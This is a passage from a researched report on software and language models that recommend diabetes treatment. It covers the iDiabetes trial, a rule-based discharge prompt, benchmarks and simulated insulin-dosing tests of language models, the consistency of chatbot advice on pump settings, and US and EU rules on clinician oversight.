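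The University of Dundee designed iDiabetes to make this comparison in Tayside, a Scottish health board area of about 418,000 people. *The iDiabetes Platform* (Lin, Leith and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to recruit up to 22,500 adults with any type of diabetes from up to 60 general practices. The trial has no exclusion criteria, so it is open to the frail and seriously ill patients whom the main insulin-dosing trial left out.

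The trial randomises whole practices (clusters) rather than individual patients, because a doctor who had seen the software's advice for one patient might apply the same idea to another who was supposed to be getting ordinary care. Each of the three arms has a target of 7,500 patients.

| Arm | Extra tests | What clinicians receive |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | None | Nothing from the platform |
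| iDiabetes (guideline support) | None | Recommendations for each patient, based on American and British guidance and routine results |
| iDiabetesPlus | Heart and liver markers, genetic scores and, for some patients, tests to confirm the type of diabetes | The same, plus advice on liver disease, predicted risks of heart attack and death, and drug advice that considers hypoglycaemia risk and predicted response |

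Clinicians see the recommendations on a dashboard, each with a written explanation. Patients can read a plainer version on My Diabetes My Way, Scotland's online diabetes portal, so they can raise a suggestion that their doctor has overlooked. Expert clinicians wrote the software's rules from guidelines, evidence and their own opinion. Because the software follows these rules and has a finite list of outputs, the developers were able to invent patients to trigger every possible recommendation and check that the software produced the right one.

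### How the trial will decide which arm did better

The main outcome has four parts, ranked by importance: death, hospital admission for any reason, kidney decline (a loss of more than 40% of function, or end-stage disease), and a fall in HbA1c of more than 0.5 percentage points (5.5 mmol/mol). The analysis pairs every patient in one arm with every patient in the other, which makes 56,250,000 pairs if both arms are full. If one patient in a pair dies first, the other patient's arm wins. If neither dies, the comparison moves to hospital admission, then kidney decline, then HbA1c. The win ratio is wins divided by losses, so 1.2 means six wins for every five losses.

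Hospital admission will probably decide most of the pairs. In their sample size calculations, Lin and colleagues considered a fall in the admission rate from 45% to 37%. If those were the shares of patients admitted, admission would decide about 65% of the pairs in which both patients survived. HbA1c, the only outcome the Exeter model predicts, would count only in pairs still tied after the first three steps. This makes the trial a better test of patients' health than of glucose predictions, but admissions unrelated to diabetes, such as for a broken wrist, will add noise.

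The trial has less statistical power than 22,500 patients would suggest, because patients at the same practice share doctors and habits and so tend to have similar results. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

where n is the number of patients in an arm, m is the number per practice, and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike patients at one practice are. With 375 patients per practice and an ICC of 0.05, the value that Lin and colleagues used in their main simulation, 7,500 patients carry about as much information as 380 independent ones. Recruiting only 40 per practice would already give about 270. The simulation did use 40 per practice, and it found an 83% chance of detecting a win ratio of 1.2. The trial is therefore large enough for its main outcome, but a rare harm could still escape it if the rate varies much between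 practices.

The ISRCTN (2024) trial registry entry lists "no real risks" to patients, on the grounds that every recommendation is already an approved part of routine care. That is too reassuring, since an approved drug can still seriously harm the wrong patient. The trial will count severe hypoglycaemia as a secondary outcome, but only when somebody calls a paramedic, so it will miss episodes that a relative treats at home. Ketoacidosis is not a separate secondary outcome, although an admission for it would count in the main outcome.

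### What iDiabetes can show about the Exeter model

There is no clear evidence that iDiabetesPlus uses the Exeter model, so it may not be the missing trial of that model. Lin and colleagues say only that "a treatment selection algorithm" predicts drug responses. As background, they cite research that used British patient records to choose between SGLT2 and DPP-4 inhibitors, but this does not establish that the trial's software uses the same method. The models that predict heart attack and death come from MyWay Digital Health, a company in which two of the investigators hold a stake or a position.

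Even if the software included the Exeter model, the trial could not isolate its effect. The Plus arm adds heart tests, liver tests, genetic scores and drug-response predictions together, and a scan that uncovers heart failure might help patients more than any ranking of drugs. The researchers will first compare iDiabetesPlus with usual care and, if that comparison succeeds, guideline support with usual care. They will compare the two versions of the software only if both of these comparisons succeed. This last comparison would show whether the extra prediction and testing improve on software that applies the guidelines.

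The trial's ISRCTN record lists no results, and publication is planned for January 2028. The record gives June 2026 as the completion date, but it was last edited in December 2024. The June date looks too early for the trial's design. Recruitment was due to run from May 2024 to August 2025, with a median follow-up of two years. If recruitment was steady, the trial would run until about the end of 2026.

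### A simple prompt at Beilinson Hospital

Doctors at Beilinson Hospital in Israel have used a much simpler tool on real patients. In *The Effectiveness of an Electronic Decision Support Algorithm to Optimize Recommendations*, Ayalon-Dangur, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) describe a program that reads the records of people with type 2 diabetes and suggests an SGLT2 inhibitor, a GLP-1 receptor agonist or both at discharge. Its rules were not learned from past patients' data and do not use HbA1c. It suggests an SGLT2 inhibitor for anyone with kidney disease, heart failure or artery disease, unless their kidney filtration is below 30. It suggests a GLP-1 receptor agonist for anyone with a BMI above 28, or above 25 with cardiovascular disease, unless they have very poor kidney function or a history of pancreatitis or certain cancers.

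The researchers compared discharge letters from five internal medicine wards in 2021, before the program existed, with letters from April to early October 2023. Both groups included only patients for whom the program recommended a drug they were not already taking. Doctors recommended at least one of the two classes to 8.5% of 1,318 patients in the first period and 22.7% of 970 in the second. Among patients discharged with a main diagnosis of heart failure, the share rose from 15% to 49%.

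This program is a useful comparison for learned models because it gives doctors a reminder without predicting how each patient will respond. Much of the heart and kidney benefit in the Exeter records probably came from these same two drug classes. If a button that applies published guidelines can get more patients onto them, trials of a learned model need to measure what its predictions add beyond a reminder. A trial that compared the model only with doctors working unaided could not separate the two effects.

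The program may not explain the whole rise. In February 2022, between the two periods, Israel's public insurance extended coverage of SGLT2 inhibitors to heart failure and kidney disease. Doctors everywhere were also becoming more familiar with both drug classes. A sixth ward that did not take part provides a partial check. Its rate rose only from 5.4% to 6.9%, and subtracting that change leaves an increase of nearly 13 percentage points. Ayalon-Dangur and colleagues rightly decline to call it a control group, since one ward's prescribing habits may be unusual.

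The patients had changed too. Those in the second period were three years younger on average, fewer had heart failure (18% compared with 25%), and more were obese (33% compared with 20%). The program found a suitable drug for 48% of patients with type 2 diabetes on these wards in 2021 and for 69% in 2023. The program's rules stayed the same, so a rise this large suggests that the wards were admitting different people or recording their weight and illnesses differently. Either could affect how often doctors recommended the drugs.

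The hospital introduced the program in stages, starting with one ward in November 2022 and finishing in April 2023. The researchers could therefore have compared wards with and without it during the same months, under the same insurance rules and treatment trends. The published analysis compares only the periods before and after the rollout.

Doctors still left both classes out of 77% of the letters in the second period. Under hospital policy, the advice appeared only if they clicked a button. The paper does not report how often they did, so it is unclear whether they read the advice and disagreed or never looked. Some disagreement would be reasonable, because the program cannot recognise frailty, poor memory or recent weight loss, and its rules for SGLT2 inhibitors do not check for previous ketoacidosis.

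### From a discharge letter to better health

Before a recommendation in a discharge letter can improve a patient's health, another doctor may have to prescribe the drug, and the patient has to take it for years. The Beilinson study did not measure health benefits or harms, but a rough calculation shows how much smaller the health effect could be than the increase in recommendations. Recommendations rose by 142 per 1,000 eligible patients. If the program caused the whole increase, every added recommendation was for an SGLT2 inhibitor, and all those patients took the drug for three years, then on NICE's figures this would prevent one or two heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths and two to four heart failure admissions, and cause between 1 and 14 genital infections. Hospital patients are sicker than most and might benefit more, but many would never start the drug or would soon stop.

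An older trial did measure how a rule-based tool affected blood results. O'Connor and colleagues, in *Impact of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Diabetes Care* (2011), randomised 11 primary care clinics in Minnesota with 2,556 diabetes patients. The software advised doctors during appointments when a patient's HbA1c, blood pressure or cholesterol was above target. HbA1c ended 0.26 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.47; about 3 mmol/mol) in the clinics that had the software. The trial predates the modern evidence for SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists, so it is of little use for today's drug choices, but it gives a realistic idea of the modest improvement in glucose that prompting doctors can achieve without learned prediction.

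Larger improvements reported in studies without random assignment need more caution. Ayalon-Dangur and colleagues cite an exploratory study of an algorithm that chose discharge drugs based on HbA1c at admission. Twelve weeks later, HbA1c had fallen by 3.2 percentage points in patients who started above 9%, but by only 0.1 in those who started between 7% and 9%. As in the RL-DITR ward trial, patients with very high glucose would probably have improved anyway.

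### What patients want from treatment

All of these tools take the goal of treatment as given, whether it is lower HbA1c or a healthier heart. Clark, Boehmer and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of life, burden of treatment, safety, and avoidance of future events*, argue that a narrow focus on glucose can leave patients with high costs, side effects and extra work while neglecting what they need. Their remedy is QBSafe, a set of conversation cards. The Patient Revolution offers a similar card set, the *My life with diabetes conversation tool*, and asks patients to pick one to three topics that matter to them and name them at the start of the appointment.

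Kasia Lipska, an endocrinologist at Yale, led a randomised trial of the QBSafe cards. According to Mayo Clinic's *QBSafe*, the trial added the cards to usual care for people with type 2 diabetes and an HbA1c above 8%, and mainly measured HbA1c and how much the illness intruded on their lives. It randomised 11 clinicians at a community health centre and included 155 of their patients, most of them poor and Spanish-speaking.

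*Yale Newsletter Highlights Diabetes Care Study, Urban Tree Planting, and Faculty Innovation* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a November Yale newsletter, reports "positive results" for Lipska's cards but gives no figures. If it refers to this trial, that description is generous, because neither main outcome clearly improved. After six months, the illness intrusiveness score was 3.9 points better with the cards (95% confidence interval 10.4 better to 2.6 worse), and HbA1c was 0.2 percentage points lower (0.9 lower to 0.5 higher). The trial included so few clinicians that it could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

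The cards did lead patients and clinicians to talk more about the burden of treatment, and visits still took 22 minutes on average. Clinicians strongly agreed that they were satisfied after 62% of visits with the cards and 19% of visits without them, though they knew which group they were in. Talking about the burden does not relieve it if the clinician has no cheaper drug or simpler routine to offer. A recommender might help by finding an acceptable alternative, but it would need what the patient had said as input.

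Patients' priorities also vary too much for a developer to set them once for everybody. MDedge's *Are you giving your patients T2D meds they want* reports on a study that asked 40 people which outcomes were very important to them in choosing a diabetes drug. Only one combination came up more than once: kidney failure, heart attack, blindness and any event causing death. Software with one fixed set of weights, like the Finnish framework's, would therefore match some patients' priorities only by chance. iDiabetes will survey patients about their preferences for its economic study, but its published description does not list those preferences among the facts that shape a recommendation.

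Some patients would be better off with less medication, an option that a ranking of five drug classes does not include. *Diabetes Deprescribing in Older Adults* (2025), a randomised trial from Northern California, tested ways to get doctors to reduce insulin and sulfonylureas in people aged 75 and over. Its abstract describes hypoglycaemia as the leading complication of treatment in older adults with type 2 diabetes. The trial involved 211 doctors and 450 patients, according to *Academic detailing increased deprescribing of diabetes meds in older patients* (2025), a news item from the American College of Physicians. Doctors cut back most often when they had attended a 45-minute online teaching session and their patients had received a brochure before the visit.

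A 78-year-old woman who has had two falls on gliclazide might gladly accept a slightly higher HbA1c to stop taking it. Her doctor could use the Exeter calculator to choose a replacement class, but it would never recommend stopping without a replacement, because it ranks options by lowest HbA1c. The last step of the iDiabetes outcome has a similar bias because it counts only a fall in HbA1c as a benefit, but any hospital admission she avoided by stopping gliclazide would count before HbA1c.

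## Language models tested on diabetes treatment decisions

A language model could suggest that the 78-year-old woman stop gliclazide without replacing it, because it can process a letter that mentions her falls and can do more than rank drug classes. Researchers have compared models' answers with past prescriptions, guidelines and specialists' choices, and have let models give insulin to simulated patients. None of these tests measured the health of real patients.

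### How a language model arrives at a drug or a dose

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a prompt describes a man with type 2 diabetes and heart failure and ends with "the best drug to add is". The model might give "dapagliflozin" 60%, "empagliflozin" 30% and everything else 10%. Chat services usually pick partly at random, following these probabilities, so asking the same question again can produce a different recommendation.

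Those percentages are probabilities of words, so a 60% probability for dapagliflozin does not mean that the drug has a 60% chance of working, nor does it estimate how much lower the man's HbA1c would be on dapagliflozin than on gliclazide. Newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers reward them in training for good answers, which improves the advice a great deal. But unlike the Exeter model, a language model never compares similar patients who took different drugs.

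Guidelines rest largely on randomised trials, so a general model that repeats a guideline correctly avoids confounding by indication. However, it has no tested way to adjust the average trial result to the individual patient.

Fine-tuning on patient records means training an existing model further on pairs of texts, typically a patient's notes and the prescription that followed. The model learns to predict what the doctor prescribed. A language model fine-tuned on the English records behind the Exeter model would suggest DPP-4 inhibitors more than any other class, because doctors chose them most often. It would do so even if those patients' HbA1c had barely changed, because the training pairs leave out the results of treatment.

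### Models trained to repeat past prescriptions

He, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three small open models on outpatient records from West China Hospital in Chengdu. The data covered 20,619 people with diabetes, and the researchers used 80% of them for training. Each input gave the patient's age, sex, diagnosis, main complaint and history, and each output gave the tests, drugs and advice the doctor had recorded.

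GLM4-9B, a Chinese model with about nine billion parameters, came closest to the doctors' wording. Its BLEU-4 score, which measures how many runs of up to four words also appear in the doctor's text, rose from 50.8 to 67.9 out of 100 after fine-tuning. Its ROUGE-L score, based on the longest sequence of words the two texts share in the same order, rose from 13.9 to 37.7.

A dangerous answer can score highly on measures like these. If the doctor wrote "insulin glargine 10 units once daily at bedtime", a model that writes "insulin glargine 100 units once daily at bedtime" matches seven of the eight words, or 88%, but recommends a tenfold overdose. "Basal insulin, ten units every night" is equivalent advice but matches only two of the eight words. The scores also don't account for whether the doctor's original prescription harmed the patient.

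In one of the paper's examples, a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and high cholesterol comes for a follow-up visit. The doctor had prescribed 11 units of insulin a day, a diabetes tablet and atorvastatin. The fine-tuned model also recommended 11 units, although the printed input includes no glucose reading, weight or earlier dose from which to calculate that number. It left out atorvastatin, the one drug that the printed diagnosis clearly supports. The original GLM4-9B gave only general advice about diet, exercise and monitoring, which was safer but of little use to a doctor.

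Five endocrinologists also rated 300 recommendations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced each one. Their ratings are better evidence than the overlap scores, and the model they rated highest was not the one with the best overlap score.

| Fine-tuned model | Text overlap (BLEU-4) | Medication accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 67.9 | 4.48 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9 | 4.26 | 3.80 |
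| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.6 | 4.68 | 4.40 |

Llama had the lowest overlap and the highest rating for medication accuracy, though the accuracy ratings differed only slightly. At least one endocrinologist judged 32 of the 300 recommendations (10.7%) potentially risky, for example because they stepped up treatment inappropriately. He et al. nevertheless conclude that doctors considered the recommendations safe, but advise against basing a decision on them alone.

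A Chinese competition in 2025 also scored models against what doctors had prescribed. *Overview of CHIP 2025 Shared Task 2* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how 95 teams in the final round tried to predict the drugs that patients with diabetes and related diseases took home from one hospital. The data covered 5,894 hospital stays between 2013 and 2023. The teams chose from 651 drugs and used models of no more than ten billion parameters.

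The winning team had a Jaccard score of 0.51. This score is the number of drugs that the doctor and the model both listed, divided by the number that either listed. If each lists six drugs and four match, the score is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. All drugs count equally, so omitting insulin lowers the score as much as omitting calcium tablets.

The organisers' sample record describes a woman in her seventies, admitted in 2015, whose diagnoses included diabetic disease of the large arteries. She went home on acarbose and repaglinide, two older glucose-lowering tablets. A model that instead proposed a GLP-1 receptor agonist, which current guidelines recommend for arterial disease, would have lost marks.

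### General models compared with doctors

In *Large Language Model GPT-4 Compared to Endocrinologist Responses*, Flory, Ancker and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, a general model, on cases with no single right answer. They gave GPT-4 and 31 endocrinologists written descriptions of invented patients and asked whether to start metformin or something else. The patients differed in features such as kidney function and a history of stomach or bowel trouble, both of which can make metformin a worse choice.

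GPT-4 chose metformin in 12% of its responses (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17), and the endocrinologists chose it in 31% (23 to 39). For patients with a history of stomach or bowel trouble, the endocrinologists still chose it 21% of the time, but GPT-4 rarely did. A doctor may know that such trouble is often mild, or that a slow-release tablet can help. In *ChatGPT n'aime pas la metformine*, an article in the French newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, a professor of medicine criticised GPT-4 for choosing expensive newer drugs too readily, while the specialists considered cost and patients' preferences.

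The researchers then changed the prompt to encourage metformin, and the rate at which GPT-4 recommended it doubled to 25%. Whoever writes the instructions for such a tool can shift thousands of prescriptions with a sentence that neither doctor nor patient sees. Repeated runs mostly gave the same answer, except for patients with intermediate kidney function. The decision about metformin is closest for these patients, so their doctors are the most likely to want advice. Flory and colleagues recommend against relying on language models until the models' answers match both guidelines and the preferences of patients and clinicians, or until the models improve outcomes.

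Mondal, Naskar and Roy Choudhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models*, used real records instead. They compared GPT-4's and physicians' plans for 50 people with type 2 diabetes against a reference plan based on American guidelines. GPT-4 left out more drugs than the physicians did (an average of 1.76 per patient, compared with 1.15) but added fewer unnecessary ones (0.40 compared with 0.68). Both made dose errors about equally often. Since GPT-4 and the physicians tended to make different mistakes, a doctor who compared the two plans might catch some of both, though a missing drug is harder to notice than an unnecessary one.

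Good exam results do not guarantee good treatment plans for complex cases. *Efficacy of ChatGPT in personalized glucose-lowering strategy development* reports that GPT-4o, a later model, passed China's qualifying exam for attending physicians in endocrinology. Its drug plans scored 82.2 on average, similar to those of general practitioners (79.8) and below those of attending physicians (86.4). Its average fell from 89.9 on simple cases to 76.1 on complex ones, where it had particular trouble with reasons not to use a drug.

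### What the benchmarks count as failure

GPT-4o also failed 33 of the 100 invented patient cases in *T2D-Bench* (Farahani, Cao and colleagues, 2026), and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed 35. Each case had a list of required identifiers, which stand for guideline rules or biological mechanisms, and a program checked whether the answer contained them. A failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model recommended the wrong treatment.

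Every failure was in a question about lifestyle. In one, a patient with high fasting glucose sleeps too little and eats too much sugar. GPT-4o-mini reasonably answered that both contribute, but it failed because it did not explain causal steps such as a rise in the hormone cortisol. Both models passed all 23 cases on diagnostic thresholds and all 23 on drugs that are unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. The failure rate of about a third therefore reflects missing explanations rather than unsafe prescribing.

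Farahani and colleagues also built a filter that returns a failed answer to the model with a list of the missing identifiers. Both models then passed all 100 cases, which is unsurprising because the list gives them the identifiers being checked. The same design could be more useful for the kidney rules, where a program can compare a recommended drug with a laboratory result.

*DM-Bench* (Cardei, Lamp and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on questions that patients might ask about their own sensor readings, meals, sleep and exercise. The benchmark has 360,600 questions based on data from 15,000 people. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and MedGemma. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 92.0%, and 99.6% of its answers passed the safety check.

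That safety figure cannot support its use as a treatment adviser, because an answer passed only if it gave no medical recommendation. The data also left out insulin and other drugs. MedGemma, a small model built for medicine, passed for safety on 81.9% of its answers but was accurate on only 43.6%, so at least 38% of its answers were rated safe but inaccurate. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers, including its own.

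### Insulin for simulated patients

Simulators allow a stricter test, because researchers can see the effects of a bad dose without harming anyone. In *Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?*, Luo and Zhu (2025) had models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families set the insulin flow for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes every 15 minutes for 16 hours. They compared the results with those of small reinforcement learning programs trained on the same simulator.

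Most of the language models did better than the best of these programs in virtual adults without any such training. None did in adolescents or children, whose glucose changes faster and for whom a dosing error is more dangerous. Asking the models to reason step by step led to excessive doses. The models made arithmetic mistakes, misread the order of events and applied clinical rules inconsistently.

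Those models were small, and much stronger ones have since appeared. In November 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DiabAgent*, tested five recent models on 212 simulated three-day episodes of type 1 diabetes. The models made a decision every hour, could ask for a finger-prick test, and kept notes about the patient. The comparison was OpenAPS, a widely used open-source program that adjusts a pump by fixed rules. The score combines three measures:

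score = 0.50 × time in a narrow range (72 to 144 mg/dL) + 0.35 × avoidance of low glucose + 0.15 × steadiness

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 out of 100, and OpenAPS scored 71.2. The other four models scored lower than OpenAPS: GPT 6.1 Sol (70.6), DeepSeek 4.1 Flash (68.6), Kimi K3.1 Pro (67.2) and GLM 5.3 Flash (66.3). The published scores imply that the simulated patients spent about 6 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL with Claude and about 8 with OpenAPS. The best general model can now roughly match a good fixed-rule program in simulation. The comparison may slightly favour the model, because OpenAPS ran every 15 minutes here but usually recalculates every five.

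Results differed widely between episodes, which the averages do not show. In one episode, a nine-year-old girl's sensor read too high while she exercised after missing breakfast. Claude asked for a finger-prick test, which showed 50 mg/dL when the sensor had shown about 94. Claude gave her sugar, recorded the discrepancy and checked again the next morning. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL 3.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% under OpenAPS.

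In another episode, an adolescent girl's insulin was leaking where the pump's tube enters the skin, so only 15% of it reached her. Claude replaced the tubing once, after about 13 hours, and her insulin delivery recovered. When the leak came back on the second and third days, Claude attributed the effects to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept ordering more insulin, 59 delivered doses in all. She spent 11% of the time in the narrow range, compared with 45% under OpenAPS. A real patient could have developed ketoacidosis, which the score does not include.

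Language models may be most useful when someone tells them what is happening to the patient. In a separate leakage case, Claude's score rose from 55 to 98 when it received meal details and written reports of events. This result comes from one simulated man, but it suggests that language models can use written reports in a way that a fixed formula cannot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences between their simulator and real bodies limit what the results mean for patients.

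### Fifty conversations about one record

The most detailed evidence on consistency comes from a single-patient test by Tim Street, who uses an insulin pump and writes the blog Diabettech. He tried an Android app called TuneMyBG on two weeks of his own data. The app packages a user's glucose and pump records with four fixed prompts, which the user pastes into any chatbot to get advice on pump settings. For *The world's first digital endo* (2026), Street repeated the test in up to 50 new conversations with each of eleven models.

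At least 96.8% of the figures the models quoted were in the patient record, but the models recommended different treatments based on them.

| Model | Setting | Advice across conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Limit on the insulin active in the body at once | Lowered in 49 of 50, to 7 units in 27 of them and otherwise to values between 4 and 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Sensitivity factor | Changed in 20 of 48, to 14 different values between 30 and 180 |
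| Llama 4 Maverick | Background insulin at midnight | Raised in 16, lowered in 7 |
| GPT-5.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6 | Safety limits on insulin | Unchanged in every conversation |

The sensitivity factor is the fall in glucose, in mg/dL, expected from one unit of insulin. Street's was 56. To bring a reading of 220 down to 110, the pump would give 110 ÷ 56, or about 2 units. With a factor of 30 it would give 3.7 units, and with 180 only 0.6. The app accepted all these values because it checks the layout of an answer but not whether the numbers make sense.

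Street advises anyone who wants a chatbot's opinion to ask three times, but this would often fail to show that the advice varies. Gemini 3.6 Flash's first suggestion was to raise his overnight glucose target in about four out of five conversations and to cut his background insulin in the rest. At those rates, all three answers would agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), so about half of users who asked three times would not learn that the model also gives different advice.

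Answers can also agree and still be wrong. In April 2026, for Diabettech's *Five AI models, three users, one finding*, Street gave five models a week of data from each of three pump users, without their current settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested a sensitivity factor of 49 to 51 for all three. One user's real factor was 91 to 163, so the suggested setting would have given that user roughly two to three times the usual correction dose. When Street asked models for typical settings without giving them any patient data, they gave a factor of about 50 to 60, so their advice seems to have come mostly from general text about diabetes. When he told the models the users' real settings, the suggestions moved much closer to them, partly because the models repeated what he had told them.

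Three users who tuned their own pumps are too few to establish how often this happens, and Street had not predicted the result. The test on his record cannot show how much advice would vary for other patients, or which of the conflicting settings would have worked best for him.

### The DTN-UK statement and the case for supervised use

Street also wrote the position statement of the Diabetes Technology Network UK, a British professional group, so the statement and the two blog tests are not independent of each other. *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models*, published in January 2026 before either test, holds that general models such as ChatGPT and Grok "cannot safely provide" insulin dosing recommendations. It warns against relying on them for urgent decisions and notes that models have occasionally given dangerous advice, such as freezing insulin, which ruins it.

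The statement accepts patients' use of chatbots to make a first estimate of the carbohydrate in a meal and to spot patterns in glucose data, provided that people check the results. It says that people must carefully review any change to insulin doses or pump settings that a model suggests. This division is sensible because the models in Street's later test were much better at reading his record than at agreeing on new settings.

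The strongest argument for supervised use is that language models can do things other recommenders cannot, such as using a patient's own account of a missed meal or a fall, while other software limits the harm from a bad answer. Li and colleagues tested one version of this in three simulated patients. An ordinary automatic program adjusted the insulin pump every few minutes, and Claude made additional decisions less often. The combination scored 3.6 to 13.4 points higher than the automatic program alone, and none of the patients had low glucose. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

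For advice that a person reviews, Diabettech suggests that developers keep to one version of the model, test it on varied records, check the content of each answer and run every analysis several times. Street also argues that an app like TuneMyBG counts as a medical device under European Union law, which would require its maker to provide clinical evidence. Showing the spread of answers would be the easiest of these changes. A doctor who sees only "lower the limit to 7 units" has little reason to question it, but would know to work out the number independently after seeing that repeated runs gave anything from 4 to 15.

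## Whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations

Developers of diabetes software generally rely on a clinician to stop a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient. Bemporad and colleagues write that AI decision support exists to assist clinicians, who can override its advice when needed. American and European law rest on much the same assumption. But the power to override does not protect the patient if the doctor fails to notice that a recommended dose of 40 units should have been 4.

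Automation bias can lead doctors to make errors of commission, such as approving an excessive insulin dose because the software recommended it, or errors of omission, such as leaving a patient with failing kidneys on a sulfonylurea because no alert appeared. Experiments that give doctors incorrect advice measure only errors of commission.

### Which tools escape regulation in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support that meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance does not discuss tools that rank diabetes drugs or recommend insulin doses in hospital, so the answers in the table are inferences from its examples.

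| Condition for exemption | Tool that ranks five drug classes | Tool that recommends hospital insulin doses |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Probably met, because it uses single results such as HbA1c | Doubtful, because it uses repeated glucose readings |
| Displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines | Probably met | Doubtful for the same reason |
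| Gives a health professional recommendations without directing treatment | Probably met, because it gives a ranked list | Probably not met, because it gives one specific dose |
| Lets the professional independently review the basis for the advice | Depends on what it displays | Depends on what it displays and on the time available |

The FDA treats one laboratory glucose result as medical information and a stream of sensor readings as a pattern, and it recognizes a continuum between them. Finger-prick tests several times a day fall somewhere in the middle. But the FDA counts a series of blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours as a pattern, so the seven daily glucose readings that RL-DITR uses would probably count as one too.

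The FDA accepts ranked lists. One of its examples is software that works out which class of allergy drug is likely to help a patient most, which is close to what the Exeter model does for diabetes. But software that ranks depression treatments from the results of past studies is a device if it provides neither the full study reports nor a way to see which studies best match the patient. Similar software for cancer drugs can be exempt if it shows both, along with the drugs' warnings. The FDA also recommends telling doctors in plain language how the developers built and tested the software, whose data they used, and which of the patient's details are missing. An American version of the Exeter calculator would therefore need to explain, for example, that its records came from England and excluded people aged 80 or over.

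Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, complained that it imposed conditions with no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Insulin tools would rarely qualify, since a patient who could reasonably receive either 10 or 12 units has more than one appropriate option. AIDA would have the same problem because it picks one combination of drugs and doses for patients who often have several suitable choices.

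Software for urgent decisions also cannot be exempt, because a professional who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA notes that automation bias increases when decisions are urgent. A nurse whose patient is about to eat has much less time to think than a doctor setting the next day's insulin on a morning round. Software that advises patients directly is always a device, and the FDA's examples include a calculator that helps people with diabetes work out their mealtime insulin.

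The exemption depends on whether doctors can review the advice. It does not require developers to show that doctors do so, although the FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. A drug-ranking tool could therefore meet all four conditions and avoid FDA review even if most doctors prescribed the top-ranked drug without reviewing the advice.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a requirement for regulated products, not a way to avoid regulation. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

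The drug-ranking and insulin tools would probably both count as high-risk, because European device law usually requires an outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that AI medical devices must comply with both the AI Act and device law.

However, the oversight duty does not yet apply to them. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices and other regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, the rules start on 2 December 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and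 August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

Some tools may be exempt from the oversight duty for much longer. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market when they take effect only if the design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy an insulin program in 2027 and use it for years under ordinary device law, without the Act's oversight rules ever applying.

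The duty could also be weakened before it starts. The amended Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including human oversight, where device law already gives equal protection. Device law is also being reformed separately. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports, and the full Parliament is due to vote the same month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). The German testing association TÜV-Verband, whose members earn money from safety testing and so have a commercial interest in keeping the stricter rules, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices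 out of the AI Act altogether.

Even in full force, the duty would ensure only that doctors are able to recognise and reject bad advice, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### What happens when the advice is deliberately wrong

The most relevant experiment would show doctors wrong insulin doses and count how many they approved. Zhongshan Hospital has completed a study that includes deliberately wrong insulin recommendations, but no results appear to be available. The evidence therefore comes from other diseases, and much of it concerns diagnosis.

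In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), an early experiment on prescribing, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in writing, some with a software recommendation and some without. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with an expert consensus. The recommendations did not significantly improve the choices overall. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose worse than they did with no recommendation. Choosing a diabetes drug class is similar to choosing an antidepressant, in that several options are usually reasonable and the doctor learns only later how well the drug worked.

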